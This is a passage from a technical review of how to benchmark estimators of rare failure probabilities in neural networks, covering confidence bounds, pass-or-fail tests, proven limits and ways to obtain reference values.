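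| RoMA | Confidence in each class | Values that pass a normality test | Number of draws, confidence threshold, strictness of the test |
| SCARCE | An encoder's output | Labelled failures and successes | Choice of ruler, samples per level, fraction $\rho$, number of moves |

Splitting on the margin score can't be used when an online service returns only the predicted class, because every correct answer looks equally far from failure. Crude Monte Carlo still works there, and so does importance sampling with a suitable proposal. Access to gradients allows more methods, but requiring it excludes systems whose owners keep the network private. A benchmark could report results separately for each level of access.

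Tuning is also a problem, because someone with a new network whose unknown $p$ is $10^{-9}$ has no correct answer to tune against. Webb and colleagues checked their settings on a small network against runs of ten billion ordinary draws. Wang, Dong and colleagues chose their best rulers by comparing them with crude Monte Carlo on 50 images. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* recommends tuning the target effective sample size for each type of network. A fair test would therefore fix the settings on separate problems, or require each method to choose them automatically and count the model calls this takes.

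## Estimates, confidence statements and proofs

Splitting, importance sampling and RoMA return a single number that estimates $p$. Other methods return an upper limit on $p$ with a stated confidence, a pass-or-fail result, or limits on $p$ that hold with certainty. These outputs mean different things and can be wrong in different ways.

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 random perturbations of a picture and the network classifies every one correctly. The engineer could report any of the following:

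| Output | After no failures in 1,000 draws | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | $p$ is about 0 | Any distance from the true $p$ |
| Confidence bound | $p$ is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence | A bound below the true $p$ in more than 5% of repeated runs |
| Decision at a threshold of 1% | Pass | Wrong answers more often than the stated rate |
| Bound that holds with certainty | $p$ is between 0 and 1 | A single case with the true $p$ outside the limits |

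The estimate of 0 has a relative error of 100% for any $p$ above zero. The 95% in the confidence bound describes the procedure, not this particular picture. If $p$ were 0.4%, about 1.8% of such runs would contain no failures, and in those runs the bound of 0.3% would be wrong. Because a valid 95% bound can be wrong in a single run, a benchmark has to repeat the method many times and count how often the bound is wrong.

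Neither the estimate nor the confidence bound proves that no failure exists. If the failure probability $p$ is one in a million, 99.9% of runs of a thousand samples contain no failures. Under continuous noise, any thousand points have a total probability of zero, so the samples alone cannot prove limits on $p$ tighter than 0 and 1. Proving tighter limits requires some knowledge of how the network behaves between the samples.

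### Confidence bounds from a count of failures

With $k$ failures in $n$ independent draws, the exact binomial upper bound $p_U$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. If $p$ were equal to $p_U$, a run would produce $k$ failures or fewer with probability only $\alpha$. With no failures the equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=\alpha$, which gives 0.30% for 1,000 draws and $\alpha=0.05$. A handy approximation at this confidence is $3/n$. A single failure would raise the bound to 0.47%.

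Many papers use inequalities with simpler formulas instead. Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr(p\ge\hat p+t)\le e^{-2nt^2},$$

gives an upper bound of 3.9% in the same example, about thirteen times the exact one. It is this loose because it allows for the variance of a fair coin, 1/4, while the variance of a rare failure is close to $p$. Chernoff bounds take the size of $p$ into account. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, use the version

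$$\Pr(\hat p\le p-t)\le e^{-nt^2/(2p)}.$$

With no failures, $t$ equals $p$ and the right-hand side is $e^{-np/2}$, so the bound is 0.60%.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to averages of other bounded quantities, such as a loss between 0 and 1. For a count of failures in a fixed number of draws, the exact bound is always at least as tight and can be computed instantly.

### Stopping early

These bounds assume that the engineer fixed $n$ before the first draw. Suppose instead that the engineer wants to show that $p$ is below 0.3% and checks the results as the draws accumulate, accepting the network if it has no failures after 1,000 draws, at most one after 1,580, or at most two after 2,100. A network with a $p$ of exactly 0.3% would pass any one of these checks about 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three about 9% of the time, and further checks would raise this figure.

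*PRoA*, by Zhang and colleagues, avoids the problem with an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the estimate stays within

$$t(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\log(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\log(24/\alpha)/1.8}{n}}$$

of the true value at every $n$ simultaneously, so the program can check after each draw and stop whenever it likes. After 1,000 draws without a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 7.8%. Part of the gap from 0.3% is the price of flexible stopping, and part comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality and from bounding the error on both sides.

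*PRoA* uses this bound to compare each picture's failure rate with a threshold of 5%. It certifies the picture once the upper limit falls below the threshold, rejects it once the lower limit rises above, and otherwise keeps sampling. With $\alpha=10^{-10}$, $t$ is still about 4.2 percentage points when the program reaches its limit of 10,000 draws, so pictures with an observed failure rate between roughly 0.8% and 9.2% get no verdict. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 14 got no verdict.

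In the same test, an earlier sampling method called SRC certified 32 pictures that *PRoA* rejected. At an error rate of one in ten billion, 32 contradictions can't be due to chance, so the two programs were probably testing different statements. *PRoA* uses the strict certification rule described earlier, which requires more than an unchanged label. Its rejections show that draws often break this rule, but not that $p$ is above 5%.

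### Pass or fail at a threshold

PROVERO, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, answers whether $p$ is at most a threshold $\theta$. The user also chooses a tolerance $\eta$ and an error rate $\alpha$, and the intended guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{Yes}\mid p\le\theta)\ge1-\alpha,\qquad \Pr(\text{No}\mid p>\theta+\eta)\ge1-\alpha.$$

If $p$ lies between $\theta$ and $\theta+\eta$, either answer is acceptable. This range can be wide. Some of their MNIST runs used a $\theta$ of 0.01% and an $\eta$ of 0.1%, so a "Yes" was evidence only against a $p$ above 0.11%, eleven times the threshold. A benchmark that counted every "Yes" with $p>\theta$ as an error would penalise the tool for answers that its guarantee allows.

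PROVERO reduces the number of draws by running easier tests first. If the threshold is 10% and the true $p$ is 30%, the program doesn't need to measure $p$ precisely. In the paper's example, it first tries to show that $p$ is below 3%, and fails. It then compares 15% with 25%, finds strong evidence that $p$ is above 25%, and returns "No". This takes 4,246 draws, while estimating $p$ to the required precision would take more than 55 million. The program divides $\alpha$ among the tests it might run, so the total error rate should stay below $\alpha$.

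The published formulas do not quite achieve this for "No" answers. Baluta and colleagues used $\theta=\eta=0.1\%$ and $\alpha=1\%$ for large image networks. With these values, the algorithm as published starts with about 16 draws and answers "No" if even one of them fails. A network with a $p$ of exactly 0.1% should get a "Yes", but this step alone rejects it about 1.6% of the time. This happens because the formula relies on a Chernoff bound that holds only when the deviation is no larger than the mean, and here the deviation is about 26 times the mean. The bound behind the "Yes" answers has no such restriction, so the flaw causes only false "No" answers. Repeated runs on a problem with a known $p$ would reveal it.

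Tit and colleagues use the Last Particle method as a test of whether $p$ is below a critical value $p_c$. The program certifies the network if it makes $m$ deletions without all of its particles reaching failure. From the Poisson distribution of the number of deletions, the probability of certification is

$$\Pr\big(\text{Poisson}(N\log(1/p))\ge m\big).$$

This probability falls as $p$ rises, so choosing $m$ to make it equal $\alpha$ at $p=p_c$ keeps the false-certification rate at or below $\alpha$ for every larger $p$. With two particles, $p_c=10^{-10}$ and $\alpha=1\%$, $m$ is 64.

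A network with no failures always passes, but one only moderately safer than required usually does not. At these settings, a network with $p=10^{-12}$ passes in fewer than one run in seven, and $p$ has to be near $10^{-14}$ for an even chance of passing. With 20 particles, a network has an even chance at a $p$ of about $8\times10^{-12}$. The two versions have the same false-certification rate at $p_c$, so a benchmark that recorded only false certificates there would miss this difference.

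With 40 moves per replacement, 64 deletions take about 2,560 model calls. If the same number of ordinary draws produced no failure, the upper bound would be 0.18% at 99% confidence, whereas the figure claimed for Last Particle is $10^{-10}$. The difference of seven orders of magnitude depends on the replacements being independent of the particles they came from. Tit and colleagues prove that the formulas become exact as the number of moves grows, provided that a move can reach every region with some minimum probability, but they don't say how many moves are enough for a particular network.

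The nine collision-avoidance cases in which Last Particle disagreed with a formal verifier don't measure the false-certification rate either. The verifier checks whether any failure exists, however unlikely, and one could exist even when $p$ is below $p_c$. Checking the promised rate would require test problems with a known $p$ slightly above $p_c$.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

PROVEN, which Weng and colleagues published in 2019, analyses the network's weights instead of sampling. According to Zhao, it bounds the network's output above and below by linear functions of the input, then applies Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that the margin score satisfies

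$$s(x+\delta)\le a\cdot\delta-b$$

for every perturbation in an $L_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, with $b>0$. A failure then requires $a\cdot\delta\ge b$. If the noise is independent between pixels, has mean zero and stays within the ball, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$p\le\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2\epsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\right).$$

The inequality here applies to a sum over pixels instead of a sum over repeated draws, so the result involves no sampling error.

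A proven bound can be very loose. For the linear classifier used earlier, with its boundary at a distance of $2.887\epsilon$, this formula gives a bound of 1.5%. The true $p$ under uniform noise is $2.9\times10^{-7}$, about 54,000 times smaller. The linear function describes this classifier exactly, so the whole gap comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a deep network, the linear function would add to the gap.

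Branch and bound can make the gap as small as the user likes, given enough time. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, divide the input space into boxes and compute limits on the network's output over each box:

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input, and with limits of 0 and 1 on $p$.
2. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bound the score over each.
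3. If the whole box is safe, subtract its probability from the upper limit on $p$.
4. If the whole box fails, add its probability to the lower limit.
5. Split the boxes that remain undecided, and repeat.

For example, a network might have two inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, and fail when their sum is at least 1.6. The true $p$ is then 0.08. Splitting the square of possible inputs into quarters shows that three of them are safe, so $p$ is at most 0.25. Splitting the remaining quarter into four reduces this upper limit to 0.19, and splitting the undecided pieces again gives a lower limit of 0.047 and an upper limit of 0.156. The limits are valid at whatever point the user stops.

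Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits converge to $p$ if the score has zero probability of being exactly zero, and if the program bounds, selects and splits boxes suitably. On a robustness problem for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, their program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. But these networks have five inputs, and no benchmark in the paper has more than eight. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST picture once would create $2^{784}$ boxes. The method is therefore more useful for computing reference values on small networks than for estimating robustness on images.

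Even these limits hold only if the program is correct. Boetius and colleagues note that their method does not account for rounding errors but could be extended to do so. In single precision, the nearest number below 1 is about $6\times10^{-8}$ away, so a program that stored PR in that format could not distinguish a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ from zero.

### Guarantees for a whole dataset

The methods so far make a statement about one input at a time. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) instead ask how often a new input will be less robust than expected. They draw inputs from the data distribution. For each one, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the size of the smallest perturbation that changes that answer. If no sampled input has both a confidence above some level and a smallest perturbation below some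 size, such inputs are probably rare.

For one confidence level and one radius chosen in advance, this is the same problem as finding no failures in 1,000 draws. Showing with 99% confidence that such inputs have a probability below $10^{-4}$ would take about 46,000 samples. Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every combination of confidence and radius at once, so that they can choose a confidence level afterwards and read off a safe radius. They use an $\epsilon$-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every region that has the relevant shape and a probability of at least $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ this takes 989,534 samples, whatever the number of pixels. Sufficiently confident answers have a probability of at least 1% in this setting, so dividing $10^{-4}$ by that probability shows that fewer than 1% of them fall short of the stated radius.

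The meaning of the certificate depends on how the program finds the distance. The PGD attack finds a nearby failure but cannot show that no closer one exists, so the certificate covers only failures that PGD would find. A formal verifier gives a proven safe radius, but to use one, Blohm and colleagues had to settle for 31,635 samples and a limit of 5%. In both cases the probability is over the choice of input, and robustness at each input is still a worst-case property.

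Blohm and colleagues also checked their guarantees on unseen test pictures, which few papers in this field do. The results disagreed with the guarantees in 19 of 230 runs, or about 8%, while the permitted error rate was 1%. The team attributes most of these disagreements to its use of validation pictures with added Gaussian noise as samples, instead of fresh data. Some may also be false alarms, because the check uses the worst result over all confidence levels. A correct proof did not ensure the stated error rate when its sampling assumption was only roughly true.

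Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, try to put proofs and statistical tests on one scale. Their measure, Tower robustness, is the probability that the network is right at a random point near a random input. This is the average PR over all inputs, with the true class as the reference. An input that a verifier has proved safe contributes 1 to the average. For the others, an exact binomial test checks whether $p$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, with error rate $\alpha$. If a fraction $q$ of inputs pass, their lower bound on Tower robustness is

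$$(1-\tau)\,\frac{q-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

The formula is very cautious because it allows for some inputs passing by mistake and assumes that the network fails as often as $\tau$ permits on those that should pass. At the default setting of $\tau=\alpha=0.1$, a network that passes on every input gets a bound of only 74%. Setting both values to 0.01 raises the bound to 97%.

A simpler method gives a tighter bound on the same quantity than Mu and Lim's formula. An engineer could perturb each of 10,000 test pictures once and count how many the network classifies correctly. If it classifies 9,400 correctly, the exact binomial lower bound at 95% confidence is about 93.6%. Mu and Lim's formula also treats $q$ as known, although in practice $q$ is estimated from a finite test set and has sampling error.

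Mu and Lim are right to prefer exact binomial tests, but their example does not support the case against the usual approximation. They consider two failures in 30 draws and a threshold of 1%. The exact test gives no evidence that $p$ is below 1%. The Agresti–Coull interval, which is based on a normal approximation, has a lower limit of 1.5%, and they take this as grounds for certifying the network. But a lower limit above the threshold is evidence against certification, so neither method supports it. They also describe this interval as *PRoA*'s method, whereas Zhang and colleagues used it only as a baseline. With no failures in 1,000 draws, the Agresti–Coull upper bound is 0.33%, slightly more cautious than the exact 0.30%.

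### Putting unlike outputs in one table

The linear classifier under uniform noise shows why these outputs are hard to rank. Its true failure probability is $2.9\times10^{-7}$, and its scores are close to normal, which suits RoMA's curve fitting.

| Method | Typical result | Result divided by $p$ | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures in 1,000 draws | 0 | 0 | None |
| Normal curve fitted to 1,000 draws | $8\times10^{-8}$ to $9\times10^{-7}$ | 0.3 to 3 | None |
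| Exact upper bound from 1,000 draws | $3.0\times10^{-3}$ | 10,000 | Holds in at least 95% of runs |
| Linear bound with Hoeffding's inequality | $1.5\times10^{-2}$ | 54,000 | Certain |

Ranking the methods by error puts the fitted curve far ahead and the only certain result, the 1.5% bound, last, while ranking them by guarantee reverses the order of these two. Neither ranking is satisfactory, because the fitted curve could be wrong by a factor of thousands on a network with an isolated region of failures, and the bound is useless to someone who needs to show that $p$ is below one in a million.

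One solution is to rank estimates, confidence bounds and proven bounds separately. Each method is then compared only with others that give the same kind of result, and nobody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a proof. But an engineer choosing a method often has to decide this, and separate rankings don't help. Some rankings would also include very few methods for large images.

Another option is to convert every output into a decision at common thresholds, such as $10^{-2}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. A bound passes the network if its upper limit is below the threshold, fails it if its lower limit is above, and otherwise leaves the case undecided. This matches how engineers use the results, and the verification competition already scores its yes-or-no answers in a similar way. However, the choice of thresholds largely determines which method wins. In the table, the exact bound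 passes the classifier at $10^{-2}$ while the linear bound is undecided, and at $10^{-4}$ both are undecided. Point estimates also get an unfair advantage, because an estimate of 0 passes every threshold even if it came from very few draws. A heavy penalty for false passes would reduce this advantage only if the benchmark included enough networks that ought to fail.

The benchmark could also report coverage and tightness together. Coverage is the share of repeated runs in which the bound holds, and tightness is the ratio of the bound to the true $p$. Both are necessary, because a program could achieve 95% coverage by ignoring the network and returning an upper bound of 1 in 95% of runs and 0 in the rest. The benchmark also has to report coverage separately for each test problem. A method whose bound always holds on 95 easy problems and never holds on five hard ones has 95% coverage overall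 but 0% on the hard ones.

However, this approach requires a trusted value of $p$ and many repeated runs. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a coverage estimate near 95% is about 0.7 percentage points. No feasible number of runs could directly check an error rate of $10^{-10}$, so the benchmark would have to test a method with that error rate at a weaker setting, such as 5%. A point estimate has no coverage unless it comes with an interval, for instance one based on the spread of several independent runs.

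Coverage and tightness are still the best basis for a shared table, because they test whether a guarantee holds and how useful it is without requiring a threshold. Estimates without an interval can appear in the same table with their relative error and a blank under coverage. Bounds meant to hold with certainty need a stricter rule, under which a single confirmed violation should disqualify the result until the fault is found. The table should also list each guarantee's assumptions, since "99% confidence" means something different for independent draws than for Last Particle after 40 moves.

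## Where ground truth for a failure rate can come from

Relative error, coverage and tightness all compare a method's output with the true failure probability $p$. Nobody knows $p$ exactly for a realistic network, so a benchmark needs a reference value, which its organisers obtain separately from the methods under test and treat as the truth when they score them.

### How accurate a reference has to be

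A reference has an error of its own, and this error enters every score. If an estimator's typical relative error is $e$, the reference's is $r$, and the two are independent, the measured error is about

$$\sqrt{e^2+r^2}.$$

An estimator with a 10% error appears to have a 10.4% error if the reference is accurate to 3%, and a 49% error if the reference is accurate only to 48%. With the less accurate reference, an estimator with a 5% error would look almost identical. Keeping $r$ below a third of the smallest error the benchmark is meant to measure limits the inflation to about 5%.

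An error in the reference looks like bias in the estimator, and running the estimator more often doesn't remove it, because every run is compared with the same reference. If the reference is 40% too high, a correct method seems to underestimate by 29%, and a method that always overestimates by 40% seems perfect. Each reference therefore needs an uncertainty interval, and two methods should count as tied if their order depends on which value in that interval is used.

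### Closed forms

A formula for $p$ leaves no sampling error at all. For the earlier linear classifier with its boundary at distance $D$, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel gives exactly

$$p = \Phi(-D/\sigma).$$

A distance of $4.75\sigma$ gives $p = 10^{-6}$ and $7.03\sigma$ gives $10^{-12}$, for any number of pixels. Uniform noise in an $L_2$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions also has a formula. For $0 \le D \le \epsilon$, the failures fill a cap of the ball, and

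$$p = \tfrac12\, I_{1-D^2/\epsilon^2}\!\Big(\tfrac{d+1}{2},\tfrac12\Big),$$

where $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard numerical libraries compute.

Tit and colleagues checked the error rates of their Last Particle test on a linear score with Gaussian noise, at a critical probability of $10^{-30}$. The program can draw each replacement particle exactly here instead of moving a copy at random, so the experiment leaves out the step most likely to go wrong on a real network. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* has a more demanding linear test because its methods still use their usual moves. It measures the average relative error over 200 runs of each setting.

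Even so, a linear classifier is an unusually easy problem. It has one flat boundary, and the gradient points towards failure from everywhere. A small change makes the test harder without losing the formula. If the classifier fails when the noise along one direction is above $D_1$ or below $-D_2$, then

$$p = \Phi(-D_1/\sigma)+\Phi(-D_2/\sigma),$$

and a small ReLU network can compute the score exactly. With equal distances, a method that finds only one of the two regions returns half the true value.

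### Very large samples

Crude Monte Carlo can provide a reference value for the failure rate $p$ if it gets far more draws than the methods under test. The number of failures gives an exact binomial confidence interval for $p$. If $p = 10^{-6}$, a billion draws produce about 1,000 failures, and the relative standard error is about 3%. If $p = 10^{-9}$, they produce one failure on average, and the standard error is as large as $p$.

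The last column of this table applies the $100/p$ rule to the reference runs in two studies. The second is described below.

| Problem | Draws per reference | Reported time | Smallest $p$ fixed to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues: car collisions, 6 inputs | $10^{10}$ | 3 minutes | $10^{-8}$ |
| Webb and colleagues: small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | $5\times10^{9}$ | 20 minutes | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
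| Webb and colleagues: large network on CIFAR-100 | $5\times10^{6}$ | 1 hour | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Small language models | $4.3\times10^{9}$ | not stated | $2.3\times10^{-8}$ |

When Webb and colleagues studied how the settings of multi-level splitting affect its accuracy, they used only collision properties with $p$ above $10^{-6.5}$. Ten billion crude Monte Carlo draws produce more than 3,000 failures for each of these, so the reference values are accurate to better than 2%. For the eight properties on which crude Monte Carlo found no failures, the reference shows only that $p$ is below about $3\times10^{-10}$, with 95% confidence. Splitting found failures for these properties, which proves that $p$ is above zero, but the experiment includes no check on the size of the splitting estimates.

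The image experiments have the same gap. Webb and colleagues estimated $p$ at a series of shrinking radii, but crude Monte Carlo could confirm the estimates only at the larger ones. At smaller radii, the splitting estimates continue along a smooth curve with barely visible error bars. Those bars show that 30 runs gave nearly the same answer, but all 30 could share the same error.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used brute-force sampling to get the ground truth for their whole comparison. They studied three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random text, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each model and each of eight input distributions, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion. They then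 chose 256 tokens with reference probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimation method only $2^{16}$, or 65,536, model calls.

One such run counts how often each token in the vocabulary ranks first, so it provides ground truth for many test problems. A benchmark of image classifiers could reuse its draws in a similar way by storing the margin score of each one. The draws would then give a reference value for the probability of reaching any score, not only zero.

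Parulekar and Liu reused these references and calculated how noisy they are. A token with a probability of $10^{-7}$ ranks first about 429 times in $2^{32}$ inputs, which gives a standard error of 5%. At $10^{-8}$ it ranks first about 43 times, with a standard error of 15%, and at $10^{-9}$ about four times, with a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu consider this noise small compared with the errors of current estimators, which range from roughly a factor of four to a thousand depending on the token. That is reasonable for now, but on the rarest tokens these references are too noisy to distinguish a method with a 10% error from one with a 30% error.

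They also repeated their comparison without tokens that had come first fewer than 20 or 50 times. Their method then no longer consistently beat its main rival under a scoring rule that penalizes over- and underestimates about equally. Excluding these tokens removes the noisiest references, but it also removes the rarest events, where their method had its largest lead. The loss of those events, rather than noise in the references, is probably the main reason for the change.

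Choosing test problems by the same noisy counts that supply their reference values biases those references upward. In Wu and Hilton's setup, a token must come first at least five times to have a reference above $10^{-9}$. A token whose true probability is $5\times10^{-10}$ has about a 7% chance of reaching five, and its reference is then at least 2.3 times too high, so an accurate estimator would appear to underestimate the probability. Using one set of draws to choose the problems and another to compute the references would remove this bias.

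### Exact counts and proven limits

On a small enough network, a program can measure the failure region instead of sampling it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal verifier to check whether a region of inputs contains any failures and whether it contains any successes. If there are no failures, the whole region is safe, and if there are no successes, the whole region fails. If there are both, the program splits the region in two and checks each half the same way. In the paper's example, two inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 give 10,201 possible combinations, of which 8,951 fail, so the failure rate is 87.7%.

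Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact count took more than three hours, and with five or more inputs it did not finish within 24 hours.

They therefore also offer an approximate count, which gives an interval with a stated confidence of at least 99%. On one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this count took four hours to place the failure rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. Crude Monte Carlo would be a better source for this reference, because none of the failure rates in these experiments is low enough to need another method. At a failure rate of 4%, 100,000 random inputs give a 99% interval only about 0.3 percentage points wide, and a network this small can process them in seconds.

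Proven limits are more useful when $p$ is small, because the computation they require depends on the shape of the failure region rather than directly on $1/p$. In the earlier example with two uniform inputs, raising the sum at which the network fails from 1.6 to 1.99859 lowers $p$ to $10^{-6}$. After nine rounds of splitting and 36 boxes, the upper limit on $p$ is already $3.8\times10^{-6}$. A few thousand more boxes bring the two limits to within about 1% of each other, while crude Monte Carlo would need ten billion draws for a standard error of 1% of $p$.

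Proven limits suit small control networks but not yet image classifiers under independent noise at every pixel, because the number of boxes grows too fast with the number of inputs. They could work for an image that changes in only a few ways, such as rotation and brightness, if the verifier can bound the network's output over those changes.

### Planted failures

Another way to get ground truth is to build failures into the network. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* to test formal verifiers. They picked a random perturbation near the edge of the permitted ball for each of a set of artificial inputs, and trained networks to misclassify these perturbed inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. A planted failure counted as hidden only if neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each found it. The benchmark has 26 networks and 206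 hidden failures.

A verifier that reports one of these inputs as safe must contain a bug. Zhou and colleagues found such bugs in three well-known verifiers. The verification competition has since adopted a version of the test. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance in the 2025 version contained a failure.

These planted failures show that $p$ is above zero but not how large it is. For one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, they lie on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. If the failure region were a cube reaching that far in each direction, $p$ would be about $10^{-82}$. But the region could extend much further in some directions, so $p$ might be many orders of magnitude larger.

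An organiser could instead plant a failure region of known probability by taking a network that a verifier has proved safe throughout the $L_\infty$ ball and adding a few ReLU units. These units sharply raise a wrong class's score only when three chosen pixels all receive noise above $0.98\epsilon$. Under uniform noise, each pixel exceeds that threshold with probability 0.01, so the failure probability $p$ is at most $10^{-6}$. If the rise is steep enough to cause failure whenever all three values exceed $0.98002\epsilon$, $p$ is also at least $0.997\times10^{-6}$. The original network can be as large as the verifier can handle.

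Such a planted region resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger built into a network, more than an ordinary weakness. Outside the region, the margin score gives no information about where it lies. Splitting would move its samples towards the original network's weakest point and might never enter the region, whereas crude Monte Carlo would hit it at a rate equal to its probability. Such regions are useful for exposing failures that a method misses, but they are a poor guide to its typical accuracy.

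### When estimators agree

If none of these sources is available, several estimators may still give similar answers. Disagreement would show that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because different methods can miss the same failures.

Formal verifiers that share code can make the same mistake. Two of the tools in which Zhou and colleagues found bugs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, use the same software library to compute bounds. The library mishandled a common type of layer that averages neighbouring values. On one network with nine planted failures, each tool had a mode that reported all nine inputs as safe. Anyone who checked one tool against the other in those modes would have taken nine wrong results as confirmed.

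Estimators can also miss the same failures even when they share no code. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the hash to the input. Suppose failure means that the first 40 bits of the hash match a given pattern. Treating the bits as random gives a failure probability of $2^{-40}$, or about $9\times10^{-13}$. Methods based on splitting, gradients or attacks would search no better than chance, so with a million model calls each, they would almost certainly all estimate zero.

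*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* produces its MNIST reference with its own method, uses it only as a guide, and computes no errors from it. A value that several methods agree on would be more trustworthy if those methods searched in different ways, such as splitting with random moves and importance sampling guided by the network's weights. It should still carry a different label from a measured reference.

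### A probability of zero

A true $p$ of zero needs separate treatment because relative error is undefined there, and only a proof or a closed form can establish that $p$ is zero. Showing that $p$ is positive is much easier. If the network is continuous and one perturbation inside the ball gives a margin score strictly above zero, all perturbations in a small region around it also cause failures, and uniform noise has a positive probability of landing in that region.

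A benchmark therefore needs three kinds of reference: a proven zero, a value with an interval, and a positive $p$ with only an upper limit. The eight collision properties that crude Monte Carlo missed belong to the last kind. Scoring them as zeros would penalise splitting for correctly finding that $p$ is positive.

Proven zeros can also make a method look better than it is. Of Webb and colleagues' 500 collision properties, 328 have no failures, so a program that always returned zero would classify 66% of the properties correctly. Splitting and crude Monte Carlo return a positive estimate only after finding a failure, so they cannot overestimate the probability on these 328, but methods that extrapolate can. For example, if a linear classifier has five equally weighted inputs, uniform noise on $[-\epsilon,\epsilon]$ and a boundary at distance $2.3\epsilon$, then $p$ is zero because the noise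 can move the input at most $2.24\epsilon$ towards the boundary. A normal curve with the right mean and variance gives $3.4\times10^{-5}$.

Tit and colleagues ran Last Particle and the ERAN verifier on 225 combinations of an aircraft collision-avoidance network and a safety property. ERAN certified 107, did not certify 112, and reached no decision on six. Last Particle certified the same 107, as it must when no failures exist, so the informative cases are the 112 that ERAN did not certify. Last Particle rejected 103 of these and certified the nine discussed earlier. Its decisions were the same in all ten runs, so repetition would not have revealed the nine disagreements.

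A verifier that often fails to reach an answer leaves the ground truth unknown for many images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, Tit and colleagues used a faster version of ERAN that can fail to certify a safe image. It certified 22% of images, while Last Particle certified 85%. For the 63% in between, the experiment does not show whether $p$ is zero, tiny, or large enough that Last Particle was wrong to certify the image.

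Verifiers can contain bugs, so a benchmark could require confirmation from two verifiers that share no code, or a proof that a separate program can check. Zhou and colleagues note that some verifiers already produce such proofs.

### From checked cases to unchecked ones

For now, references are available for very rare failures on simple or artificial networks, and for more common failures on realistic ones. An engineer usually wants to know about very rare failures on a realistic network. To trust an estimator there, the engineer has to argue from the cases that someone has checked:

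1. The checked cases resemble the unchecked ones in whatever affects the estimator's error.
2. The error grows predictably as $p$ falls.
3. Settings that work on the checked cases also work on the unchecked ones.
4. Therefore, a method that is accurate on the checked cases will be accurate on the unchecked ones, or at least inaccurate by a predictable amount.

Researchers can check a failure rate only if the network is small or linear, it has few inputs, or failures are common, so the cases they can check may not resemble the harder ones. The best way to address this is to keep the network and the image fixed and reduce only the noise, as Webb and colleagues did. Researchers can then check the estimator by brute force at the larger noise levels, and the failure regions stay the same as the noise shrinks.

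However, the regions that matter most can change. Suppose that a network has a large failure region beyond a flat boundary at distance 5. A second region begins at distance 3, but also requires the noise at two other pixels to point in a narrow range of directions, which has a probability of $10^{-4}$ at any noise level. Under Gaussian noise,

$$p(\sigma)\approx\Phi(-5/\sigma)+10^{-4}\,\Phi(-3/\sigma).$$

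At $\sigma = 2$ the narrow region contributes about 0.1% of the failures, so a method that always misses it would pass any realistic check. At $\sigma = 0.8$ the narrow region causes 98% of the failures, and the same method underestimates $p$ by a factor of about 44. Its estimates would still follow a smooth curve as $\sigma$ decreases. Reducing the noise in small steps gives better evidence than switching to a different network, but it can't rule out this kind of error.

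Theory gives some support for assuming that error grows predictably as failures become rarer. Going from a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ only doubles the relative variance of an ideal version of Last Particle. But real methods can get worse much faster. In the linear test of *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, random moves caught up with gradients at $10^{-6}$ but not at $10^{-12}$, and a test at $10^{-6}$ alone would not have revealed this difference.

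Some checks on a method need no reference. If the samples have not moved far enough, doubling the number of moves should change the estimate. Webb and colleagues saw their estimates settle as they added moves, although rarer failures needed more of them. Such checks are useful, but a method can pass them and still be wrong.

Parulekar and Liu's splitting method works on a language model's internal activations, using a fitted approximation to their distribution. Some of its estimates were at least a thousand times too low, even though the program accepted moves at the intended rate and the samples quickly stopped resembling their starting points. Differences between repeated runs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the error. The fitted distribution probably caused the underestimates. On random hexadecimal text, one of the inputs they tested, estimates were this far off for 92% of tokens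 with a Gaussian approximation and for about 0% with the heaviest-tailed one.

That fault does not arise for noisy images when the program samples from the exact noise distribution. But the internal checks have the same limitation there, since they cover only the regions the samples have reached.

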